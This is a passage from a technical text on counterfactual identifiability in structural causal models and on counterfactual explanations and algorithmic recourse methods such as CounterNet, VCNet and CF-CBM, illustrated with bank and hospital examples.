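The answer to an intervention question is different because it describes the average over all customers. If the bank raised everyone's income to 2 and the background terms average zero, the average score would be 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. This customer would score higher because she would keep her unusual savings habits and whatever else raised her score. The model also implies that one more unit of income adds 0.75 to every customer's score. This follows from the assumption that background terms are added on, and the bank has not observed the effect for any single customer.

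Recorded values do not always determine the background terms exactly. For a model with one background term U, Gendron and colleagues combine the three steps in a formula:

P(y | do(x), x′, y′) = sum over u of P(y | do(x), u) × P(u | x′, y′)

Here x′ and y′ are what happened, and x is the value the variable might have had instead. Abduction supplies the last factor, the probability of each background value given what happened. Prediction then averages the outcome over those values.

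### Two models that disagree about one patient

A severely ill patient at the hospital got no treatment and did not recover, and we want to know whether she would have recovered with treatment. We assume that the hospital's graph is correct, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the hospital knows the exact recovery rates of severe patients, which are 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without it.

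Model A, the hospital's original SCM, draws U_R uniformly between 0 and 1. A severe patient recovers if U_R is below 0.5 with treatment, or below 0.3 without it. Model B is the same except that, with treatment, a severe patient recovers if U_R is 0.5 or more.

| Value of U_R | Without treatment | With treatment, model A | With treatment, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Recovers | Recovers | Does not recover |
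| 0.3 to 0.5 | Does not recover | Recovers | Does not recover |
| 0.5 to 1 | Does not recover | Does not recover | Recovers |

Since the patient did not recover, her U_R is between 0.3 and 1, with every value equally likely. In model A, treatment would have saved her if U_R is below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. In model B, it would have saved her if U_R is 0.5 or more, which has a probability of 0.5/0.7 = 5/7, or about 0.71.

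The two models have the same graph and the same probability tables, and they give the same probabilities for every intervention. A randomised trial could not distinguish them, because no patient can both get the treatment and go without it. The trial would find recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.3 under both models.

Any model that fits these rates must give an answer within this range. Take 100 severe patients and let a be the number who would recover with or without treatment. Then 50 − a would recover only with treatment, 30 − a would recover only without it, and 20 + a would not recover either way. None of these numbers can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 30. Of the 70 patients who do not recover when untreated, 50 − a would recover with treatment. That share ranges from 20/70 when a is 30 to 50/70 when a is 0.

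The same reasoning works for any yes-or-no treatment and outcome. Write p₁ for the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ for the rate without it, both among patients like her. The chance that treatment would have saved an untreated patient who did not recover is then

at least max(0, p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Balke and Pearl published methods for bounding counterfactuals in 1994, and Tian and Pearl published others in 2000.

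If treatment never harms a severe patient, then nobody recovers only without treatment, so 30 − a is zero and the answer is 2/7, the lower end of the range. Even under this assumption, the model gives a probability rather than a yes or no, because the records do not show whether this patient was one of the 20 whom treatment would have saved or one of the 50 whom it would not.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

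Abduction has a single answer when the mechanism is *bijective*, meaning that, for fixed values of the parents, each possible value of the variable comes from exactly one value of the background term. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) shows that several older kinds of model have bijective mechanisms.

| Model | Mechanism |
|---|---|
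| Additive noise | V = g(parents) + U |
| Location-scale | V = l(parents) + s(parents) × U, with s always positive |
| Post-nonlinear | V = h(g(parents) + U), with h invertible |

The bank's equations are bijective because their noise is additive, but the hospital's recovery mechanism cannot be. A bijective mechanism with a yes-or-no outcome would need a background term with only two values. If one value had probability p, the recovery rate in every group of patients would have to be p or 1 − p, but the rates are 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8.

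Knowing that a mechanism is bijective is not enough to determine the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives an example in which a coin toss sets A to 0 or 1. The outcome V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when A is 0, and between 1 and 2 when A is 1. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, three mechanisms produce this pattern. The table applies each of them to a case with A = 0 and V = 0.8.

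| Mechanism | Recovered U | V if A had been 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V = A + U | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| V = A + 1 − U | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| V = U when A = 0, and V = 2 − U when A = 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The mechanisms A + U and A + 1 − U give different background terms but the same answer, because both keep the case at the same percentile. A value of 0.8 is higher than 80 per cent of the outcomes with A = 0, and 1.8 is higher than 80 per cent of those with A = 1. The mechanism that changes direction moves the case from the 80th percentile to the 20th.

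Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state the condition that rules out such a change for a single variable. The background term must be independent of the parents, and the variable must either rise with it for all values of the parents or fall with it for all of them. The data then determine the counterfactual, which is

v* = Q(F(v | pa) | pa*)

F gives the percentile of the actual value v among cases with the actual parents pa, and Q gives the value at that percentile among cases with the changed parents pa*. An additive noise model meets the condition because V always rises with U.

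Keeping every case at its percentile is a strong assumption, because it implies that a patient who does better than most without a drug would also do better than most with it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to the assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor protects nobody, and they note that its plausibility depends on the subject. The assumption could easily fail for a drug that helps the patients who would do worst without it and harms those who would do best.

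Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also prove a result for a single outcome variable that shares a hidden cause with its parents. It requires an instrument, meaning a measured variable that affects the outcome only through those parents and is independent of the outcome's background term. The instrument must have at least as many distinct values as the parents do, and must influence them strongly. The mechanism must still be monotone.

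### Why several dimensions are harder

The percentile rule requires ordering cases from low to high, but outcomes with several components have no single natural order. Suppose a treatment affects two blood readings. Among untreated patients, the readings are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Treatment leaves each curve unchanged but makes the readings correlate at 0.6. For an untreated patient with readings of 1 and 0, several reasonable rules give different answers about what her readings would have been with treatment.

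| Rule | Reading 1 with treatment | Reading 2 with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her percentile on reading 1, then her percentile on reading 2 among patients with the same reading 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same, but starting with reading 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Move patients as little as possible overall, measured by squared distance | 0.95 | 0.32 |

All three rules correspond to bijective mechanisms that fit the records and the results of any trial. Infinitely many other bijective mechanisms fit them too. The two background terms follow independent bell curves of equal variance, so a model can rotate them by any angle for treated patients without changing the distribution of the readings.

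Other measured variables can rule out these rotations. Suppose older patients tend to have a higher reading 1, with or without treatment, and age does not affect reading 2. A model that rotated the background terms by a quarter turn under treatment would make age affect reading 2 among treated patients, which would not match the records.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' back-door theorem makes this idea precise. It requires measured variables Z that account for all the dependence between the parents and the background term. For an outcome with d dimensions, the distribution of the background term must also vary enough with Z. At every background value u, there must be d + 1 values of Z for which the lists

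(density at u, slope of the density in each of the d directions)

are linearly independent. With some smoothness conditions, being bijective is then enough, and the mechanism need not be monotone. If nothing measured shifts the background terms, the theorem does not apply, even when there is no confounding at all.

In one simulated test, each case is a point at a known angle on an ellipse of unknown width and height, and the model must predict where the point would be at every other angle. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' model had an average error of 1 per cent when a suitable Z was available, and 607 per cent when the simulation assigned the angle at random and the model had no Z.

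### Models that agree on every counterfactual

The bank does not need to know a customer's true background terms, because A + U and A + 1 − U gave the same answer with different ones. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, work out how much two models may differ while still agreeing on every counterfactual question. They call two models *exogenously isomorphic* if the models share a causal order and there is a one-to-one relabelling h of each background term such that

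- relabelling turns the distribution of the background terms in one model into their distribution in the other;
- each mechanism gives the same value after relabelling, f′(parents, h(u)) = f(parents, u), whatever the values of the parents.

The relabelling must not depend on the parents. For A + U and A + 1 − U, the relabelling is h(u) = 1 − u. Matching A + U with the mechanism that changes direction would require h(u) = u when A is 0 and h(u) = 1 − u when A is 1, so those two models are not isomorphic. Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models give the same answer to every counterfactual question, including those that combine several interventions.

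Their most practical result concerns *triangular monotonic* models. If a variable has several components, the modeller puts them in a fixed order. Each component depends on its own background term and those of earlier components, and it either always rises or always falls as its own term increases. The data determine every counterfactual if the true model has this form, the modeller knows the causal order of the variables, the background terms of different variables are independent, and the observed distribution has a positive density everywhere. The causal normalising flows described earlier have this form, so the result applies to them under the same conditions.

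For the two blood readings, this result gives 1 and 0.6 if reading 1 comes first, and 0.8 and 0 if reading 2 comes first. The theorem guarantees a single answer once the modeller has chosen an order, but nobody can tell from data which order is right. Chen and Du also have a theorem for bijective models in general, but it requires knowing in advance how the mechanisms map actual values to counterfactual ones, which they acknowledge is hard to verify.

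### Optimal transport

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid choosing an order by using *optimal transport*, which moves one distribution onto another with the smallest average squared distance. The mathematician Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that, under fairly general conditions, only one map does this. The map T is also monotone in a sense that works for several dimensions:

(T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

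The dot product multiplies matching components and adds the results, so the condition means that the direction from one point to another never turns by more than a right angle.

For each value of the parents, the method uses one such map from the background terms to the outcome. A neural network represents the map as a flow, which gradually transforms background values into outcomes. The method runs the flow backwards with the actual parents (abduction), then forwards with the changed ones (prediction).

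The theorem assumes no hidden common causes, as many background dimensions as outcome dimensions, and densities that stay between two positive limits on bounded regions without dents or holes. It also takes the background terms to be spread evenly over a cube. Under these conditions, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual map is unique and preserves the order of cases. But their proof uses a weighted dot product. They guarantee the version with the ordinary dot product only under a further condition, which holds, for example, if the derivatives of the two maps give the same product in either order.

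They also call the distribution of the background terms essentially arbitrary, and suggest that a standard bell curve could replace the cube. In several dimensions, this choice can change the answer. With two independent background terms of variance 1, the untreated patient's readings would have been 0.95 and 0.32. If the first term has variance 4 instead, the same procedure gives about 0.98 and 0.42, although both models fit the data perfectly. The answer is therefore unique only for a given distribution of the background terms, which nobody observes.

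On the ellipse test with random angles, the method's average error was 0.76 per cent. An ordinary flow without optimal transport had an error of 2.3 per cent, so most of the drop from 607 per cent came from other differences between the models. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also used true counterfactuals from a validation set to decide which version of each model to keep, which a hospital could not do because it has no true counterfactuals.

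### Dropping monotonicity

Some physical systems break the monotone assumption. When a robot pushes an object, the same small disturbance can turn the object left or right depending on where the robot touches it. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, ask what can replace the assumption. They give a counterexample to show that invertible mechanisms are not enough, and a similar one works for the bank. Suppose U_M follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that the true equation is

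M = 0.5X + U_M for incomes below 1.5, and M = 0.5X − U_M for higher incomes

Since U_M is equally likely to be positive or negative, this equation produces the same data and the same results for every intervention as the original. But the customer who saved 1 more than expected on an income of 1 would have saved 1 less than expected on an income of 2. Her savings would have been 0, and her score would have been 1.35 instead of 2.75.

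Tan and colleagues prove that two models with invertible mechanisms, the same causal order and the same observed distribution are exogenously isomorphic if and only if the relabelling between them does not depend on the parents. They define a class of models that meet this condition when compared with every other model that fits the data equally well.

Taken literally, that requirement excludes nearly every model, even the simple monotone model Y = U. If U follows a bell curve centred on zero, a rival that reverses the sign of U whenever X is negative fits just as well, and the relabelling between the two models depends on X. Reversing the percentiles of any continuous background term for some values of the parents produces a similar rival. The theorem therefore describes what two models must share to agree, but it gives modellers no condition they could check or defend for a single mechanism.

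In simulations where mechanisms abruptly changed direction, Tan and colleagues' method had a mean squared counterfactual error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone triangular model. Observed data alone cannot reveal such reversals, so this success must also depend on assumptions in the method that suited the simulations. In a simulated physics task with a door, the method correctly predicted whether each of 32 altered attempts would have succeeded, but so did two ordinary neural predictors. In a simulated box-pushing task, it was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a linear model. Tan and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the pushing task having fewer reversals.

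### Which conditions data can test

Data can refute some of these assumptions but cannot confirm any. The table assumes that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden common causes.

| Assumption | Evidence that would refute it | What could still be wrong if no such evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment never harms | A group, defined before treatment, that recovers less often with treatment | Treatment harms some members of each group and helps more |
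| Additive noise | Prediction errors whose spread or shape changes with the parents | The background term acts in opposite directions for different parents |
| One continuous variable always rises with its background term | None | The background term acts in opposite directions for different parents |
| One particular order of components, or optimal transport | None | Another rule describes how the components move together |

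The coin example shows why passing a test proves little. If the true mechanism is the one that changes direction, V − A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of A. The data therefore pass every test for additive noise, and an analyst would answer 1.8 when the truth is 1.2. The assumption that a mechanism is monotone can't be tested at all, because the percentile rule can reproduce any distribution of a single continuous variable.

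Researchers who generate counterfactual images often use three checks instead:

- *Composition*: changing nothing should return the original image.
- *Effectiveness*: after a change to a variable, the image should show its new value.
- *Reversibility*: undoing the change should restore the original.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues applied these checks to chest X-rays. When they changed the disease variable, a classifier's score for detecting disease differed from its score on real X-rays by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for an earlier method. They warn that such results do not show the counterfactuals are identifiable. For example, the mechanism that changes direction passes all three checks. It returns 0.8 when A stays at 0, gives a value between 1 and 2 when A becomes 1, and goes back from 1.2 to 0.8 when A returns to 0.

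Giving the same patient both treatments at different times is the closest thing to a direct test. This can work for a stable condition such as chronic pain, assuming the patient's background terms stay the same between treatments, but not once the patient has died or been cured.

### Reporting a range

If nobody can defend an assumption that selects one answer, the model's output should include both ends of the range and the assumption behind any single figure within it, since the figure alone would hide that assumption. For the severe patient, the output could state that treatment would have saved between 29 and 71 of every 100 such patients, and that the figure is 29 if treatment never harms anyone.

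Doctors can often say something about harm even if they cannot rule it out. Let h be the share of severe patients who would recover only without treatment, which lies between 0 and 0.3. Then

chance that treatment would have saved her = (0.2 + h) / 0.7

If the doctors are confident that h is at most 0.05, the range narrows to 0.29–0.36. Their belief about h has to come from outside the records, as with the sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders.

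Sampling error widens the range of 2/7 to 5/7. The hospital has 400 treated and 100 untreated severe patients, which gives each end a 95 per cent margin of about 0.12, so an interval that includes sampling error runs from about 0.17 to 0.83. Recording more patients would shrink the margins but leave the distance between 2/7 and 5/7 unchanged.

Recording more about each patient can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the severe patients, treated or not, carry a genetic marker. Carriers recover 90 per cent of the time with treatment and 10 per cent without it. For the others, the rates are 10 per cent with treatment and 50 per cent without it. The average recovery rates are still 50 per cent with treatment and 30 per cent without it, but the bounds are now much narrower for each group.

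| Severe, untreated patient who did not recover | Chance that treatment would have saved her |
|---|---|
| Carries the marker | 0.89 to 1 |
| Does not carry it | 0 to 0.20 |
| Nobody tested her | 0.57 to 0.71 |

The range narrows even for the patient nobody tested, because the hospital now knows the recovery rates in both groups. The narrower range excludes the earlier figure of 0.29, because treatment must harm some of the patients without the marker.

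Without further assumptions, the range for a continuous outcome can be too wide to be useful. The bank could then show the answers under the few mechanisms its experts find plausible, such as 2.75 if thrifty customers stay thrifty at any income and 1.35 if the habit reverses. The two-copy training described earlier as a test of identifiability can also search for the highest and lowest counterfactual answers, though it may understate the true range.

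## Giving counterfactual explanations from inside the model

A bank that refuses a loan can tell the customer which changes to her file would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues proposed such *counterfactual explanations* in 2017. The usual method searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's decision:

minimise distance(x′, x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the customer's file, x′ is the altered file and h is the model's decision.

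A *structural counterfactual* changes one variable and lets the others respond according to the SCM, whereas the search for the nearest change edits some entries in the file and leaves the rest alone. *CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021) notes that research on counterfactual explanations is unrelated to counterfactuals in causal inference, despite the shared name.

The bank's equations show how much this matters. The customer's score is 0.4 × income + 0.7 × savings + 0.55, and each extra unit of income adds 0.5 to her savings. With an income of 1 and savings of 1.5, she has a score of 2. Suppose she needs 2.75 for a loan.

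| Change | Size needed to gain 0.75 points |
|---|---|
| Raise income, hold savings fixed | 0.75 / 0.4 = 1.875 |
| Raise savings, hold income fixed | 0.75 / 0.7 = 1.07 |
| Raise income, let savings respond | 0.75 / 0.75 = 1 |

An explanation that holds savings fixed describes the scoring formula correctly, but the income raise it gives, 1.875, is nearly twice what she needs. Her savings would grow with her income, so a raise of that size would increase her score by 1.41.

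### Recommending interventions

*Algorithmic recourse* means giving people actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that such advice should consist of interventions rather than changes to features. They prove that changing just the features listed in a nearest-change explanation is sure to produce the listed profile only if those features affect no others. After a raise of 1.875, the bank's customer would match the explanation only if she spent everything she would normally have saved from it.

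In her case the recommended change is too large, but such advice can also fail outright. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice field uphill because a model predicts better yields at higher altitude. Moving up 100 metres also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may cancel the gain.

They therefore replace the search for a nearby file with a search for a cheap action A:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

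The profile x_A is what the SCM predicts for this person after the action, with her background terms unchanged. The easiest such action never takes more effort than acting on a nearest-change explanation, provided that both are allowed, because the new search also includes actions that hold variables fixed.

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky customer, the nearest-change method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan by two months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Among 50 rejected people, the nearest-change advice took on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice with one type of predictor and 65 per cent more with another. However, they calculated these savings with a causal graph they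 had assumed and linear equations they had fitted, so the figures do not show that the advice would work for real borrowers.

The method needs a correct graph, no hidden common causes, and correct, invertible equations that still hold when the customer reapplies. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a later method that needs only the graph and finds actions that work with high probability. That probability still depends on the graph and on assumptions about the noise.

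The modeller must also decide how an action changes the causal model. A customer might borrow money from her family to increase her savings while continuing to save part of her income. Karimi and colleagues represent this by adding the borrowed money to the result of the savings equation, rather than cutting the arrow from income to savings.

### CounterNet

Most methods produce counterfactual explanations for a predictor that is already trained, and many run a new search for each person. CounterNet trains a predictor and an explanation generator together. An encoder turns the input into a short code, and the predictor computes its output from that code. The generator takes the code and the output of the predictor's last hidden layer, and outputs an altered input x′. During training, x′ goes back through the encoder and predictor to check whether the prediction has changed.

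For a yes-or-no decision with true label y and predicted probability ŷ, training minimises a weighted sum of three averages over the data:

- (y − ŷ(x))², which rewards accurate predictions;
- (ŷ(x) − (1 − ŷ(x′)))², which rewards an opposite prediction for x′;
- (x − x′)², which keeps the change small.

The first two goals conflict, so training alternates between them. Each batch produces one update for accuracy and another for the explanations.

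Guo and colleagues used six datasets to compare CounterNet with five methods that explain a finished predictor. Validity is the share of explanations that change the prediction. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The table includes three of the five methods. Like CounterNet, C-CHVAE and VAE-CF use a generator network, but they train it after the predictor.

| Method | Validity, range over six datasets | Distance, home credit | Distance, student exams | Time per explanation |
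|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Wachter and colleagues | 76–100% | 5.4 | 13.2 | 1.0–2.1 seconds |
| C-CHVAE | 62–100% | 5.4 | 22.5 | 3–434 milliseconds |
| VAE-CF | 38–100% | 7.7 | 21.4 | 1.4–2.7 milliseconds |
| CounterNet | 99–100% | 4.4 | 20.1 | 0.3–1.4 milliseconds |

CounterNet's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary predictor's on every dataset. Its speed comes mainly from using a network instead of a search, since VAE-CF, which also uses a network, is fast too. Joint training seems to contribute more to validity than to speed.

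The results on distance are less clear. CounterNet made the smallest changes on three datasets, but the search made much smaller ones on the student data. Only 80 per cent of the search's explanations there were valid, however. On a breast tumour dataset, a method called ProtoCF matched CounterNet's perfect validity with changes about half as large, but many of them were so small that people might ignore them. When Guo and colleagues removed the smallest changes, ProtoCF's validity fell to 33 per cent and CounterNet's only to 94 per cent.

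### VCNet

CounterNet's altered profiles may not resemble any real person. *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a *conditional autoencoder*, a network that compresses an example into a code and rebuilds it from the code and a class. Shared layers feed both the autoencoder and the predictor, which supplies the class probabilities.

VCNet's training minimises the prediction error, the error in rebuilding the example, and a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Training uses no counterfactuals. To explain a refusal, VCNet encodes the customer's file with the class "refused" and rebuilds it with the class "approved". Ideally the code carries everything about the customer that is unrelated to the decision, so the rebuilt file still resembles the original.

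Guyomard and colleagues compared VCNet with CounterNet and with a version of VCNet whose autoencoder they trained after the predictor.

| Dataset | Validity: VCNet | CounterNet | VCNet, trained afterwards | Distance: VCNet | CounterNet | VCNet, trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 99% | 84% | 7.7 | 7.2 | 17.3 |
| Online courses | 100% | 99% | 74% | 11.7 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
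| Home credit | 100% | 99% | 77% | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Student exams | 96% | 100% | 46% | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Titanic survival | 92% | 99% | 38% | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| Breast tumours | 100% | 100% | 59% | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

The clearest evidence for joint training comes from comparing VCNet with the version trained afterwards, because the two designs are otherwise nearly the same. Joint training raised validity on every dataset, with little effect on accuracy and mixed effects on distance. On all six datasets, VCNet's profiles were closer than CounterNet's to real examples of the new class, but usually required larger changes. Both methods need only one pass through the network, with no search. Guyomard and colleagues leave a comparison with other developers' after-the-fact methods to future work.

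A realistic profile follows the correlations in the data, which may not match the effects of an action. Among the bank's customers, those with savings 1 higher typically have incomes 0.5 higher. A generator that has learned this correlation may raise both together, but saving more would not raise a customer's income.

### Counterfactual concept bottlenecks

For images, a list of altered pixels explains very little. Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore generate the alternative at the level of concepts. Their model, CF-CBM, can answer three kinds of question, which they illustrate with a knee X-ray:

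- *What?* The encoder turns the image into a code z, predicts concepts c from it, and predicts the class y from the concepts. It finds a narrow joint space and bone spurs, so it predicts grade 2 arthritis.
- *How?* A user changes a concept and the model recomputes the class. Without bone spurs, it still predicts grade 2.
- *Why not?* The user requests another class y′, such as grade 1. The model draws a second code z′, based on z, c, y and y′, and predicts a second set of concepts c′ from it. The result is a knee with bone spurs but no narrowing.

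The same networks turn both codes into concepts and both sets of concepts into classes. Training draws y′ at random for each image and maximises the average of

λ₁ log p(c | z) + log p(y | c) + λ₃ log p(y′ | c′) − λ₅ × difference(z, z′)

minus three further penalties on the distributions of the codes. The first two terms reward correct concepts and classes, the third rewards alternative concepts that lead to the requested class, and the fourth keeps the two codes close.

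The arrow from c to c′ in the model's diagram means only that the model computes the second set of concepts partly from the first and learns to keep the two similar. This learned similarity is not a causal mechanism, so it doesn't show what would happen to the other concepts if a doctor changed one. The "how?" answers have the same limit, as in any flat bottleneck.

Dominici and colleagues nevertheless suggest that users act on these alternatives, for example by saving 10 per cent more each month to get a loan. That advice would need causal support from elsewhere.

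Dominici and colleagues compared the model's explanations of its own predictions with those from four generators that they added to an ordinary concept bottleneck after training. The model's validity averaged 98.5 per cent across simple shapes, sums of handwritten digits and photographs of birds, compared with 86.9 to 94.3 per cent for the generators. It also changed close to the smallest possible number of concepts. An explanation took less than a second for the shapes and a few seconds for the birds, about as long as with VAE-CF and VCNet. The two generators that search step by step took from over a minute to a few hours.

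Joint training also changed how the model reached its predictions. In one test, shape determined the class, but colour was strongly correlated with it. Changing the colour altered the prediction 17 per cent of the time in the ordinary bottleneck and 2 per cent in CF-CBM. Dominici and colleagues attribute this to training the model to change few concepts in its counterfactuals, which leads it to rely on few concepts. In this test it kept the right ones, but the training objective does not distinguish concepts that determine the class from those that are only correlated with it.

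### Why an explanation can be bad advice

A correct explanation may list changes that nobody can make, such as becoming five years younger. Developers can exclude such changes, but they need more than a list of forbidden features. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change, such as race, from features that a person can change only by changing other features, such as a credit score. One action may also affect several features. Taking a better-paid job raises a customer's income but resets her length of employment, which could count against her.

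There may also be many explanations to choose from. The bank's customer could reach 2.75 through income, savings or any mixture of the two, and which change is smallest depends on the units. If the bank recorded savings in units half as large, the required rise in savings would be 2.14 instead of 1.07, and raising income by 1.875 would become the smallest change. Showing several options lets the customer pick one that suits her. CF-CBM can generate several alternatives for the same image, but someone still has to decide which ones to show.

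Other advice improves the score without improving what the score is meant to predict. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which may raise a credit score but does not make anyone better at repaying loans. Causal recourse does not rule this out by itself, because Karimi and colleagues count an action as successful if it changes the model's decision. By that standard, borrowing from family to increase a bank balance succeeds. To exclude such actions, the modeller has to add repayment to the graph and require that any recommended action improve repayment.

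Such gaming can also make the advice stop working. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants with high balances repay their loans, 70 per cent of those with low balances do, and the bank lends only to groups with a repayment rate of at least 85 per cent. If 100 people with low balances borrow enough to join 100 people with high ones, the group's repayment rate falls to 80 per cent. Once the bank retrains its model on the new records, it refuses the whole group, including the people who had high balances to begin with.

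Avasarala and colleagues look for a *stable* model, one that retraining reproduces after people follow its advice. They use linear equations to calculate how each action changes both the features and the real outcome. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if people's responses are extremely weak, a condition too narrow to give a bank much practical assurance. In simulations with a partly synthetic loan dataset, retraining settled quickly when responses were weak and never settled when they were strong. On credit card data from Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every response strength they tried.

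Avasarala and colleagues conclude that advice based on causes reduces gaming. This is plausible, but their main experiments vary the cost of actions and the strength of responses rather than comparing causal with non-causal advice. They also assume the causal model is known and leave uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### Causal advice from a wrong graph

If savings affect income instead of the reverse, the bank's equations fit its records equally well but give different advice.

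| Action | Gain if income affects savings | Gain if savings affect income |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Raise savings by 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Raise savings by 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Each of the first two actions takes the least effort under its own graph but doesn't get the customer a loan under the other. Raising savings by 1.07 takes a little more effort and gets the customer a loan under both graphs.

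*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a search method. The method uses 128 cases to fit equations to every graph in a Markov equivalence class, then looks for the least demanding action that works under all of them. The researchers compared this with using one graph picked at random and with requiring success under only some of the graphs. Each test used 1,000 simulated people, and the researchers knew the true equations. The table gives the number of recommendations that worked, out of the number made.

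| Simulated setting | One random graph | Every graph must agree | Some graphs may disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 557 of 945 | 896 of 906 | 882 of 925 |
| 20 variables in a chain | 181 of 433 | 251 of 341 | 184 of 436 |
| Loan, people can change savings directly | 912 of 946 | 925 of 937 | 909 of 937 |
| Loan, savings change only through other variables | 121 of 143 | 17 of 19 | 186 of 202 |

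The threshold for agreement among the graphs in the last column was 80 per cent for the first two rows and 50 per cent for the loan rows. The last row used a wider set of eight graphs.

With three variables, about four in ten recommendations from a single graph failed. Requiring agreement almost eliminated the failures, and the recommended actions required only slightly more effort. In the first loan setting, a random graph did nearly as well, probably because people could change their savings, which do not affect the other features in the true model.

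Requiring all the fitted models to agree can leave most people without advice. When nobody could change savings directly, this requirement produced recommendations for only 19 people. Relaxing it helped far more people in that case, but not in the 20-variable chain. All 436 recommendations for the chain passed a fresh test against the required share of fitted models, but only 184 worked under the true equations. The relaxed rule allowed a recommendation to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

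These tests probably understate the difficulty for a real bank. Li and colleagues always included the true graph among the candidates and assumed no hidden common causes. If a bank used a discovery algorithm to learn the candidates from its own records, the true graph might not be among them, and agreement among the candidates would then be weak evidence that the advice works.

### The case for explanations without causes

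Supporters of nearest-change explanations, including Wachter and colleagues in their original proposal, say these explanations have the advantage of not needing a causal graph. "With savings of 2.57, our model would have approved you" is true of the model regardless of what affects savings. If the customer's savings really are 2.57, she can have the record corrected. A similar statement about gender helps an auditor check for bias, even though no customer could act on it.

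These explanations are also easy to check. The bank can run the altered file through the predictor before showing it to anyone, and discard any explanation that fails. For VCNet on the Titanic data, about 8 per cent fail. Checking that a change is the smallest possible is harder. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that their generator, unlike exact search methods, does not guarantee the smallest change.

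Building the generator into the model does not make the prediction easier to follow. Guyomard and colleagues point out that VCNet's explanation plays no direct part in producing the output. The explanation gives the customer a second input and its decision, but she still can't trace how the network reached either decision. She can see more of how CF-CBM reaches a decision, because its prediction passes through the concepts.

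The defence works for a bank that only wants to explain its model's decision, but not for one that tells the customer to save more, since that is a claim about what her actions will cause. Karimi and colleagues suggest the name "contrastive explanations" to distinguish explanations of the decision from this kind of advice. A bank with a credible graph could tell her both that savings 1.07 higher on the same income would have changed the decision and that, if she keeps her saving habits, a raise of 1 should be enough next time.

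## Testing what the transparency is worth

A bank that builds a causal graph into its credit model can tell a customer which variables led it to refuse her credit. The graph alone does not show what the model's "savings" variable measures, how changing it affects the score, what happens to real customers who save more, or whether the customer understands any of this. An evaluator can check each point separately.

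| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the variables mean what their names say? | Compare cases that differ only in the named property | The model ranks the cases in the wrong order |
| Does the output respond as the graph predicts? | Set each variable by hand | The output changes without a path in the graph, or ignores a variable that should matter |
| Does the graph agree with the world? | Run an experiment and compare it with the model's forecast | The measured effect differs from the forecast by more than chance allows |
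| Can the intended reader use the model? | Ask people to predict its behaviour and make decisions, with and without the explanation | The explanation makes no difference or makes them worse |

It makes sense to start with the names. If the "savings" variable really tracks age, an experiment on savings will test the wrong thing.

### Why causal form is not enough

Any neural network already has a kind of causal graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats each internal activation as a variable and the network's connections as the arrows. Each activation is a fixed function of the ones that feed into it, and the distribution of inputs supplies the randomness, so the network and its inputs together form an SCM. An engineer can set any activation to zero and compute exactly what the network would have done, but she learns little from this if she doesn't know what that activation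 stands for.

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) make the same point about explainable AI ("XAI"). They divide a model into a diagram of variables and processes, an implementation of each process, and an *interpretation*, which links parts of the model to terms that people understand. An interpretation can be abstract ("S is severity") or concrete ("S = 1 means a severe case"). The vector labelled "bronchitis" in a concept graph model has an abstract interpretation, but nobody can say what its individual numbers mean.

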